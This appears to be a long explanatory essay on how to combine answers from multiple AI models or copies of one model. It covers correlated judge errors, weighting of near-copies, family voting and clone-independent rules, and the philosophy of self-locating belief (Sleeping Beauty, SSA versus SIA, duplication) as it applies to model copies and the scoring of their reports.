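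| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An operator can identify the best judge only by testing the judges on labelled questions. Without labels, the operator would have to pick one at random, and on the main set the average judge was right 67.5 per cent of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel.

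Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more diverse. Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide. Keeping only the best judge from each family, which cut the panel from nine judges to seven, lowered it to 1.93. The smaller panel size alone would have lowered it only to about 2.09, so the best judges were more alike than the rest, as Goel and colleagues' result would suggest.

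The task probably contributes to the low figure. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and the "right" answer is sometimes the view of a narrow majority of annotators, so the judges may all have a good reason to miss it. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, since the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

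### When mixing models pays

Other studies found large gains from mixing different models. In Liu's jury study, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered a problem once, and the most common answer was chosen. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, this four-run vote was right 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for a vote among 32 runs of Qwen3-235B alone.

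However, part of that gap may exist only because some of the other models were better than Qwen. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its accuracy to 77 per cent, whereas removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50. To separate the effect of mixing models from differences in their accuracy, Liu also compared panels of different models with panels of repeated runs, averaged over the same four models so that the members were equally accurate. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems and on graduate-level science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the size of the benefit is uncertain even where it looks large. Liu also notes that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal.

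Forecasting is another favourable case. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic asked which five forecasts to average if an operator can use only five. They gave the same evidence on 113 questions from a tournament on the website Metaculus to five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to forecast. The best combination was two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

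Grok ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest member to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were similar enough for either to replace the other.

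These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so a team of five copies was impossible. In a separate test, they let the weights of three models vary freely, so one model could have received all the weight. The best weights were 56 per cent for the trained model, 26 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-5. This supports mixing models, but they did not check this result on new questions either.

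Talebirad and colleagues found that the median of three different models' estimates was better than any single model's. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the errors partly cancelled.

These results are compatible with those of *Nine Judges* because the studies compare their mixtures with different baselines. A mixture of models usually beats its average member. It also beats additional runs of one model if the other models are about as accurate and their errors are less alike. Beating the best member is much harder, and the Fermi study's mixtures did not do so either.

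A short calculation shows how accurate a second model has to be. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, model B's have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is ρ. Ignoring bias, the average of one report from each has an error variance of

(1 + s² + 2ρs) / 4

The average's variance is below A's own variance of 1 if s² + 2ρs is less than 3. At a correlation of 0.47, averaging A with B is better than using A alone if B's typical error is less than about 1.32 times A's. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.05. A near-copy must therefore be almost as accurate as the original to be worth including with equal weight, while a more independent model can be noticeably less accurate and still help.

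### Weights for near-copies

Suppose five runs of model A each give an event an 80 per cent chance, and one run of model B gives it 40 per cent. All six runs have seen the same evidence. The combined forecast is 73 per cent if every run counts equally and 60 per cent if every model does. Weighting by run treats model A's five runs as separate sources, while weighting by model does not account for their average being less noisy than a single run.

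The *least-variance weights* minimize the expected squared error of a weighted average. To find them, suppose each report's error has mean zero and variance 1, the errors of two runs of A have a correlation of 0.9, and the errors of a run of A and a run of B have a correlation of 0.6.

1. The five runs of A are interchangeable, so they get equal weights and we can replace them with their average. Its error variance is 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92.
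2. The covariance between that average's error and B's error is 0.6, because each run of A has a covariance of 0.6 with B.
3. Let w be the total weight on A, so that B's weight is 1 − w. The variance of the combined error is 0.92w² + (1 − w)² + 2 × 0.6 × w(1 − w).
4. Since w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) = 1, this is the same as 0.6 + 0.32w² + 0.4(1 − w)².
5. The 0.6 is the error that both models share, and no choice of w can reduce it. The rest is smallest when 0.32w = 0.4(1 − w), so w = 0.4/0.72, or about 0.56.

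The weights are therefore 56 per cent for A and 44 per cent for B, and the combined forecast is 0.56 × 80 + 0.44 × 40, or about 62 per cent. Each run of A gets about 11 per cent, a quarter of the weight of B's only run.

| Runs of A | Least-variance weight on A | Combined forecast | Forecast if every run counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 53% | 61.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 56% | 62.2% | 73.3% |
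| 1,000 | 57% | 62.9% | 80.0% |

A's weight never exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent, however many runs of A the operator adds. If every run had equal weight, a thousand runs of A would leave B with almost no influence on the result.

The gain from finding the exact weights is small in this example. The combined error has a variance of 0.778 with the least-variance weights, 0.780 if each model counts equally, and 0.833 if each run counts equally. If an operator has no labelled questions for measuring the correlations, a good default is to average each model's runs and then average those results across models, provided the models are about equally accurate.

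The same method works for any number of families if models within a family have one error correlation and models from different families have another, lower one. Each family's weight is proportional to 1/(V − c), where V is the error variance of the family's average and c is the error correlation between families. In the example, this gives 1/0.32 for A and 1/0.4 for B, again a ratio of 56 to 44.

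### When the best weight is negative

So far, we have assumed that A and B are equally accurate. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of B's errors is s times that of a single run of A. The covariance of B's errors with those of A's average is then 0.6s, and the weight on B that minimizes the variance of the combined answer is proportional to 0.92 − 0.6s. This weight falls to zero when s is about 1.5 and is negative for larger s.

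With s = 2, for example, the weights are 111 per cent for A and −11 per cent for B, and the combined forecast is 84 per cent, higher than any of the reports. The shared error affects B much more than A, so B's much lower report suggests that this error is pulling both down. The best estimate is therefore above A's 80 per cent.

Negative weights also occur in practice. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models forecast prediction-market questions without web search. Douven used logistic regression to fit the weights on 160 older questions, then tested the result on 94 newer ones. Nine of the models received negative weights. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (a rank correlation of 0.48). The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its own accuracy (−0.08).

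The learned weights had a Brier score of 0.241 on the newer questions, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so the plain mean did worse than that and the learned weights only slightly better. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and scored 0.243. That formula can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, so it may do well mainly because it avoids confident mistakes. Some models had probably seen the answers to the older questions in training, and the weights may partly reflect which ones had.

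Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results from 16 groups of models, with over 1,000 questions in each group. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined using learned weights, matched or beat the group's strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so an operator would still need to find a good one in advance. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

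Learning weights from the correlations between nine judges means estimating 36 correlations, and small errors in them can change the weights a great deal. On one test in *Nine Judges*, weights based on the measured correlations closed 21 per cent of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. On another test, they did worse than a simple majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy changed the result by 0.2 points at most, because their accuracies were too similar for the weights to overturn many votes. With few labelled questions, it is safer to estimate only two correlations, one for judges in the same family and one for judges in different families, and to rule out negative weights.

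### One family, one vote

For verdicts, the simplest way to stop a large family of models from dominating is to take a vote within each family and then count the result as one vote. Bugaud tested this with 17 models from eight families, five of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Both stages of the family vote gave more accurate models more weight, as did the ordinary vote it was compared with.

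| Questions about images | Best single model | Ordinary vote | One vote per family | Weaker discount for family size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general) | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 82.9% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| GQA (several steps of reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Bugaud emphasises the questions that the best model got right and the ordinary vote got wrong, which make up 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of each set. Voting by family answered 18 to 26 per cent of these correctly. The ordinary vote answered none correctly because Bugaud selected questions it had got wrong. Voting by family also got some questions wrong that the ordinary vote had got right. On VQAv2, it corrected 375 of the ordinary vote's wrong answers but replaced 404 of its right answers with wrong ones.

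Giving each model family one vote works badly when some families are weak. On TextVQA, one family's only member was right just 46 per cent of the time but had a full vote, while five good Qwen models shared one. Sharing a vote also discards the useful information in disagreements between models in the same family.

The weaker discount in the last column avoids the worst of this. It divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4. A family of five then has 5^0.6, or about 2.6, times the weight of a single model, compared with five times in an ordinary vote and roughly the same weight in a family vote. The least-variance formula gives a similar figure, about 2.3 times, for five equally accurate models with Bugaud's correlations for VQAv2 (0.67 within families and 0.53 between them). The weaker discount still improved on the ordinary vote by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

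### Clones in an election

Social choice theorists met a similar problem in elections. The economist Nicolaus Tideman opened a 1987 paper by recalling that, at 12, he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Michelle would presumably have won easily if Charlotte had not divided her supporters.

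Tideman called a set of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from that set, or which other candidate wins if no clone does. The plurality rule fails this test, as the school election shows. It can fail in the same way when copies of a model vote on free-form answers. If half of the copies that answer correctly write "Lyon" and the other half write "Lyons, France", a wrong answer may get more votes than either version unless the operator first groups the answers by meaning.

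Tideman's clones are candidates, but a similar test makes sense for copies of a model, which are voters. The combined answer should not change when someone adds an exact replay of an existing run. Counting every run equally fails this test, since each replay of A moves the forecast closer to 80 per cent. Averaging by model passes the test, and so do least-variance weights if the operator knows which runs are replays. If the operator mistakes the replays for fresh runs, least-variance weights still limit the damage, because the table above shows that A's weight cannot rise above 57 per cent.

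Near-copies are harder to weight because no natural line divides clones from separate sources. If each family gets one vote, the result depends on where the operator draws that line. Bugaud tested several groupings of 11 of the models. Voting by family was right 86.4 per cent of the time with all the Qwen models in one family, 86.9 per cent with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and 87.0 per cent with Qwen2.5 divided further by training method. With every model as its own family, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to how similar two models' errors are. In *Nine Judges*, the three pairs with the most similar errors each paired models from different firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of only 0.44. Measured correlations are therefore a better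 basis for weights than family names, if the operator has enough labelled questions to estimate them.

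## What should a copy believe when it does not know which copy it is?

In every case so far, the number of copies has not depended on the answer to the question they were asked. Now suppose it does. Experimenters put an observer to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake one copy of the observer, in room 1. If it lands tails, they wake nine copies, one in each of rooms 1 to 9. The rooms look identical, and no copy can see its room number. Every copy knows this procedure, and the experimenters ask each one for the probability that the coin landed heads.

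Some philosophers argue that a copy should assign heads a probability of one half, because the coin is fair and waking up gives it no information about the toss. Others argue for one tenth, because a copy could be in any of ten positions and only one of them occurs if the coin lands heads. The right answer depends on what a copy can infer from being awake, and on whether nine copies in identical states count as nine observers.

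### Two rules, two answers

Each answer follows from a rule for *self-locating belief*, which is belief about who, where or when one is. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who exist in your world. Heads and tails each start with a probability of one half, and you split the tails half equally among the nine copies in that world, so each gets 1/18. Waking up is compatible with all ten positions, so heads stays at one half.

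Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you also weight each world by the number of observers in your situation. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and tails gets 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, so the probability of heads is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5), or one tenth.

| Position | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Tails, each of rooms 1 to 9 | 1/18 | 1/10 |

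Burock (2025) points out in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that both calculations have counterparts in ordinary statistics. Suppose a forest contains either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and a guide shows you a wolf from whichever pack is there. Seeing a wolf gives you no evidence about the pack's size, so the probability of the smaller pack remains one half. If instead both packs live in the forest and you spot one of the fifteen wolves at random, the probability that it belongs to the smaller pack is 5/15, or one third.

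With wolves, the right calculation depends on how you came to see the animal, which you can find out. A copy has no similar process to ask about, because nobody picked it from a pool of possible observers. Burock concludes that the puzzles arise because the selection process is unspecified, and that observers raise no problem that marbles would not.

### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the debate has been about a similar case with one person and no copies. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put someone, usually called Beauty, to sleep for two days. They wake her on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Elga asks how confident she should be that the coin landed heads when she wakes on Monday without knowing the day. Her possible wakings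 correspond to the copies, except that tails leads to two wakings instead of nine copies.

Elga argues for one third.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world would hold on both days, so she should find them equally likely. "Tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must therefore have had equal probabilities before she learned anything.
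2. Suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers don't need the coin until Monday night, so they could toss it then. She would be predicting the toss of a fair coin, and her probability of heads should be one half. "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must therefore also have had equal probabilities.
3. All three possibilities are equally likely, so each has a probability of one third.

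The same argument gives the copies a one-tenth probability of heads. The experimenters could wake the copy in room 1 first, then toss the coin to decide whether to wake the other eight. A copy that learned it was in room 1 would then give heads a probability of one half, and all ten positions would be equally likely. Counting over many repetitions also gives one tenth, since in a thousand experiments about 500 copies would wake after heads and about 4,500 after tails.

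In *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga* (2001), David Lewis accepted the first step and rejected the second. He argued that Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her probability of heads should remain one half. The two tails wakings then have a probability of one quarter each. If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out only "tails and Tuesday", and her probability of heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4), or two thirds.

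Lewis's Beauty is therefore two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis argued that "it is Monday" gives her information about the future, namely that she is not in it now, and that known chances settle what to believe only for someone without such information. The result is harder to accept with nine copies, because by the same reasoning a copy that learns it is in room 1 should give heads a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/18), or 90 per cent.

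Elga's answer also has a strange consequence. On Sunday, Beauty gives heads a probability of one half, although she is certain that on Monday she will rationally give it one third, without having learned or forgotten anything in between. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who is certain she will rationally hold a belief later should hold it now. Elga gives up the principle. Beauty's position in time, which was irrelevant to the coin on Sunday, becomes relevant when she wakes, because heads has a probability of one half if today is Monday and zero if it is Tuesday. Her one third is the average of these, with Monday weighted twice as much as Tuesday.

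*Double halfers* answer one half both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. Nick Bostrom defends a "hybrid" view of this kind in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007). This view seems to break the usual rule for updating on evidence, since removing "tails and Tuesday" from Lewis's probabilities gives two thirds for heads. Bostrom argues that it does not, if the rule is applied carefully to evidence about one's own location. Most published papers on the problem favour one third, but the disagreement continues.

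### What each rule costs

Both rules have troubling results when the "coin" is a theory about the universe. The standard objection to SIA is the *presumptuous philosopher*. In Burock's short version, the scientific evidence is evenly balanced between a theory of a universe with a trillion observers and a theory of one with a trillion trillion. A philosopher announces that the second theory is a trillion times more likely because its universe has more observers. Even if an experiment then favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would favour the larger one by a million to one.

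Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is nevertheless the better rule and that we should consider accepting this consequence. One point in SIA's favour is that a copy that learns it is in room 1 gives heads a probability of one half, as one would expect for a fair coin. Tails starts with nine times the weight of heads, but only one in nine tails copies is in room 1, so the two factors cancel.

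Under SSA, nothing offsets the second factor, so a copy in room 1 becomes 90 per cent confident of heads. The *doomsday argument*, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, applies the same reasoning to humanity. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the two seem equally likely at first. A person drawn at random from all of them is a thousand times more likely to have your place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion. Under SSA, your place in that order is therefore enough on its own to raise the probability of the smaller total from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

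SSA also requires a *reference class*, the set of observers from which you imagine yourself drawn. So far, the class has contained only the copies. Suppose it also includes n other people, such as the experimenters, who exist whichever way the coin lands. A random member of the class is then a copy with probability 1/(1 + n) after heads and 9/(9 + n) after tails. The second probability is larger, so finding that you are a copy is evidence for tails.

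| Other people in the reference class | Probability of heads under SSA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 16.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% |

SSA does not specify which row to use. SIA gives one tenth in every row because it counts only observers in the copy's own situation.

### Are the nine copies equally likely?

SSA and SIA both treat a tails copy as equally likely to be in any of the nine rooms. Elga defends this assumption in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the moon, receives a message from people who never lie. They tell him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should assign equal probability to being Dr. Evil and being the duplicate, and so should surrender.

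The principle behind this, which Elga calls Indifference, is that you should give equal probability to being any of the individuals in the same possible world whose experiences you cannot distinguish from your own. It does not apply across possible worlds, so it does not imply a 50% probability that you are a brain in a vat. It also cannot be used to choose between one half and one tenth, because the heads copy and the tails copies are in different possible worlds.

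Elga argues for Indifference by way of a man named Al.

1. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him, and both wake in states that neither can tell apart. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. The toss affects nothing, so adding it should not change Al's view of who he is.
2. On waking, Al should give heads 10 per cent. If he learned that he was Al, he should still give it 10 per cent, because the coin has no bearing on who he is. "Heads and Al" is therefore one ninth as likely as "tails and Al".
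3. Suppose he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga claims that heads should again stay at 10 per cent. "Heads and Al" is then one ninth as likely as "tails and the duplicate".
4. "Tails and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" are therefore equally likely. Since the coin is irrelevant to who he is, Al is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al.

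To support the third step, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes has the same information as in step 3. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, since he already knew that someone would wake in this state. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But anyone who woke would reason the same way, and would be wrong nine times out of ten.

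Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the coma case assumes what Elga wants to prove. Let p be the probability that Al gives, in the version where both wake, to being Al. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads in the coma case is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This is 10 per cent, as Elga claims, only when p is 0.5. If p is 0.9, it is 50 per cent. Someone who trusts his memories of being Al can therefore reject Elga's claim about the coma case without contradicting himself. The coma case may still persuade people who find it more obvious than Indifference, but others need not accept it. Azhar and colleagues themselves regard equal probabilities as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either identity.

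Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, questions whether Al should have a precise probability at all. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, he distinguishes *risk*, where there is good reason to assign particular numbers, as in roulette, from *uncertainty*, where there isn't, as with the price of copper in twenty years. He represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities, so treating two identities alike requires only that both get the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, rather than exactly one half each.

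Weatherson also argues that risk can turn into uncertainty. Suppose Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives the die a one-in-six chance of having landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She has no basis for assigning a probability to horse 2 winning, so she no longer has a precise probability for the die landing on 2. In the coma case, the coin landed heads if and only if the person awake is Al. If he has no precise probability of being Al, he no longer has one for heads either.

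Another of Weatherson's objections involves infinitely many duplicates, each with its own serial number. If a duplicate treats every number as equally likely to be its own, each number must have a probability of zero, yet the probability that it has some number is one. This violates *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities in an endless list must add up to the probability that one of them is true. The problem does not arise with nine copies. Some probability theorists also reject the rule, and Weatherson does not claim that his argument is conclusive.

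### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that reason places no constraint on such beliefs beyond consistency. Her argument depends on distinguishing *superficially* from *purely* self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without a clock is uncertain about the time, but this uncertainty is only superficially self-locating, because biological processes determined when they woke and an outsider could assign the same probabilities to the possible waking times. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the facts about the world are settled and the only open question is which person in it you are.

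One of Adlam's examples has two identical copies of a woman, one with blue hair and one with green. Before they see their hair, each can ask "which one am I?", but no physical process put her into one body and not the other. An outsider can't ask the same question, because it would amount to asking whether the blue-haired copy has blue hair. But if one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, an outsider can ask which dye stings, and evidence about dyes would help answer that.

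On this view, a copy has good reason to assign heads a probability of one half, because a coin toss is a physical process. But it may divide the other half among the nine rooms in any way. Adlam mostly sets aside cases that mix the two kinds of uncertainty, though she suggests that her view supports the double halfers.

It seems odd for a copy to be certain, for no reason, that it is in room 7. If all nine tails copies believed this, eight would be wrong. Adlam replies that arguments of this type assume a practical goal, such as having as many copies as possible be right, and that rationality does not determine which goals to have. The odds a copy should accept in a bet also depend on who collects the winnings.

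### One experience or nine

We have assumed so far that nine copies are nine observers. But suppose they are exact replays of one another, so that the same program goes through the same steps nine times. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*, and defends Duplication.

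Bostrom also argues against Unification on ethical grounds. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, and torture would do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite. If it is, chance has produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

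Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments get a reading of 3.1 instead. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because far more observers get the correct reading than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, each possible experience would occur exactly once, and correct readings would be no more common than wrong ones.

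The philosopher Arnold Zuboff supports Unification with a case in which surgeons exchange two identical brains piece by piece. You never seem to move across the operating table, yet your brain ends up on the other side. Zuboff infers that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be two experiences throughout, no matter who has them.

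Bostrom asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious and imagines running it on a computer made of copper wire. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart. Before the insulation goes in, current could flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Afterwards, the halves could respond independently to different inputs. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, even though the currents don't change.

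By this test, nine identical requests on one server probably count as nine computations, because an operator could change one prompt and leave the other eight outputs essentially unchanged. If the server computed a reply once and sent it to nine users, there would be only one computation.

The result is less clear if someone splits the computer gradually. Suppose they double each component separately and rejoin the signals after each one. Bostrom thinks this adds no experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to support any. As the doubled stretches become longer, one will eventually be complex enough to produce experience by itself, and that part of the experience then occurs twice.

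He also considers an imperfect insulator that lets signals cross at random, and concludes that in some such cases the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. Nobody has settled how to use a fractional count when calculating a probability. If the tails world had 2.5 experiences and that number replaced the nine in the SIA calculation, the probability of heads would be 1/3.5, or 29 per cent.

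### Steering expectations by copying

If copies count separately, whoever controls the copying seems able to change what others should believe. Elga admits that this makes him uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in his base, all in the same mental state as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. On reading the message, he would then think he was most likely one of those brains and refuse to surrender. His opponents could respond by creating thousands of brains of their own, and he could respond by creating millions.

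Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, adds the possibility that copies merge again. Suppose you are a computer program holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You arrange that, if you win, a trillion copies of you will wake for ten seconds, see the result, and then merge into one. If every copy counts, the odds are about a thousand to one that you will wake to see a win. The merged program remembers winning, so it seems that you should expect to remain a winner after the merge. For everyone else, your chance of winning is still one in a billion.

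The coin example uses smaller numbers to show the difficulty. Suppose the copies learn how the coin landed and, if it landed tails, the experimenters merge the nine copies ten seconds later. What should the observer expect, before the toss, to experience? Yudkowsky discusses five responses and is not satisfied with any of them.

- The observer could expect tails with 90 per cent probability, both during the ten seconds and after the merger. Copying would then be a way of steering one's own future without influencing the coin.
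- The observer could expect tails with 90 per cent probability during the ten seconds and 50 per cent afterwards, as Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky. But anyone who sees tails will still remember it after the merger, so by the ordinary rules the later probability can't be lower than 90 per cent.
- There may be no fact about which later person the observer will be. It would then make no sense to expect one's own future more than a stranger's, and selfishness would be incoherent.
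- Identical copies may add no weight. The experimenters could get around this by showing each copy a slightly different scene and erasing the memory of it before the merger.
- Copying might follow a rule like the one in quantum mechanics, where splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged. The trick would then fail, but Yudkowsky knows of no such rule for computer programs.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Duplication versus probability* (2018) argues that "where will I end up?" has no answer for someone about to be duplicated, because nothing random happens when the duplicate is made. He imagines a messenger who has fallen into a deep hole. The messenger can pull a lever that creates a duplicate of him outside, or break the lever and use its wires to climb out, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If delivering the message is all that matters, he should pull the lever, because one of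 the two will certainly be outside. Being in both places for certain is therefore different from having a 50 per cent chance of being in either. Armstrong also argues that copies who cannot tell themselves apart are in effect one agent.

### If the nine copies are exact replays

For exact replays, choosing between Duplication and Unification matters as much as choosing between SSA and SIA. The table gives the probability of heads when the reference class contains only the copies.

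| How identical copies count | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Separately (Duplication) | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Once (Unification) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under Unification, there is one observer whether the coin lands heads or tails, so SIA gives neither outcome extra weight. SSA's answer also no longer depends on the reference class. With one experimenter in the class, SSA gives 35.7 per cent if the replays count separately and 50 per cent if they count once.

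However, Unification combined with SIA makes the answer depend on trivial details. Suppose the experimenters paint each of the nine rooms a different colour and, after heads, choose the single copy's room at random. While its eyes are shut, a copy is in the same state as all the others and gives heads a probability of one half. It then opens its eyes and sees, say, a blue wall. After tails, some copy was certain to see blue, but after heads the chance was only one in nine. The probability of heads therefore falls to (1/9) / (1/9 + 1), or one tenth. Any other colour would have the same effect, so the copy knew before looking that it would change its answer to one tenth.

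Ordinary runs of a language model differ from exact replays in a similar way. Nine copies that receive the same prompt start in the same state, but after a few sentences probably no two are still in the same state. Under SIA, the answer would then be close to one tenth on either view of duplicates.

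## How should an outsider use reports that depend on the number of copies?

A copy in one of the rooms may give heads a probability of one half or one tenth, depending on which rule it follows. Someone outside the experiment who collects the copies' reports knows the procedure but not how the coin landed. How a report should change his own belief depends mostly on how it reached him. He can be right to stay at one half even when a copy is right to say one tenth, and he can convert one number into the other if he knows how many copies each outcome produces.

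As before, one copy wakes after heads and nine after tails. All the copies report the same number because they start in the same state and reason the same way.

### How scoring fixes the answer

If the outsider rewards the copies for accuracy, the best number to report depends on how he adds up their errors. Let p be the reported probability of heads. Under the Brier score, each copy's penalty is (1 − p)² after heads and p² after tails. Summed over the copies, the expected penalty is

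½(1 − p)² + ½ × 9p²

The slope of this expression is −(1 − p) + 9p, which is zero at p = 1/10. Suppose he averages the penalties within each experiment instead. The nine equal penalties after tails then average p², and the expected penalty is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

which is smallest at p = 1/2.

| Reported probability of heads | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
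| 30% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2005) derived two answers for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Reporting a one-third probability of heads minimises her expected total inaccuracy across wakings, while reporting one half minimises her expected average inaccuracy. The answers differ only because the number of wakings depends on the coin. If she woke twice either way, the total would always be double the average, so the same report would minimise both.

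More generally, suppose heads has a prior probability of π and leads to n_H copies, while tails leads to n_T. The average is smallest at π. The total is smallest at

π × n_H / (π × n_H + (1 − π) × n_T)

which is the SIA answer. The squared penalty matters here. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the truth, the copies would minimise the total by giving heads a probability of zero, and every report would have the same expected average.

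Kierland and Monton think that Beauty may choose either goal, since all the opinions involved are her own. For duplicates they favour the average, because a believer should try to get her own beliefs right and should not sacrifice accuracy to reduce other people's errors. They also object that the total leads her to weight possibilities by the number of duplicates. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. Someone who weights possibilities this way would become more confident of this hypothesis every second, until she was almost certain. Frank Arntzenius told them that he avoids this by giving the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, but then no evidence could raise it.

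Not everyone accepts that the average favours one half. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues that one half is dominated even on average accuracy, whereas one third is not. (An answer is dominated if some rival does better however things turn out.)

Kierland and Monton's argument about duplicates concerns what a copy should aim for in its own beliefs, so it doesn't settle how an outsider should score the copies' reports. If each copy acts on its own number and every mistake costs the outsider money, he loses the sum of those costs. Kierland and Monton make a similar point with a case in which each copy will suffer pain equal to its inaccuracy. A utilitarian would then have an ethical reason to minimise the total inaccuracy, whatever she should aim for in her own beliefs.

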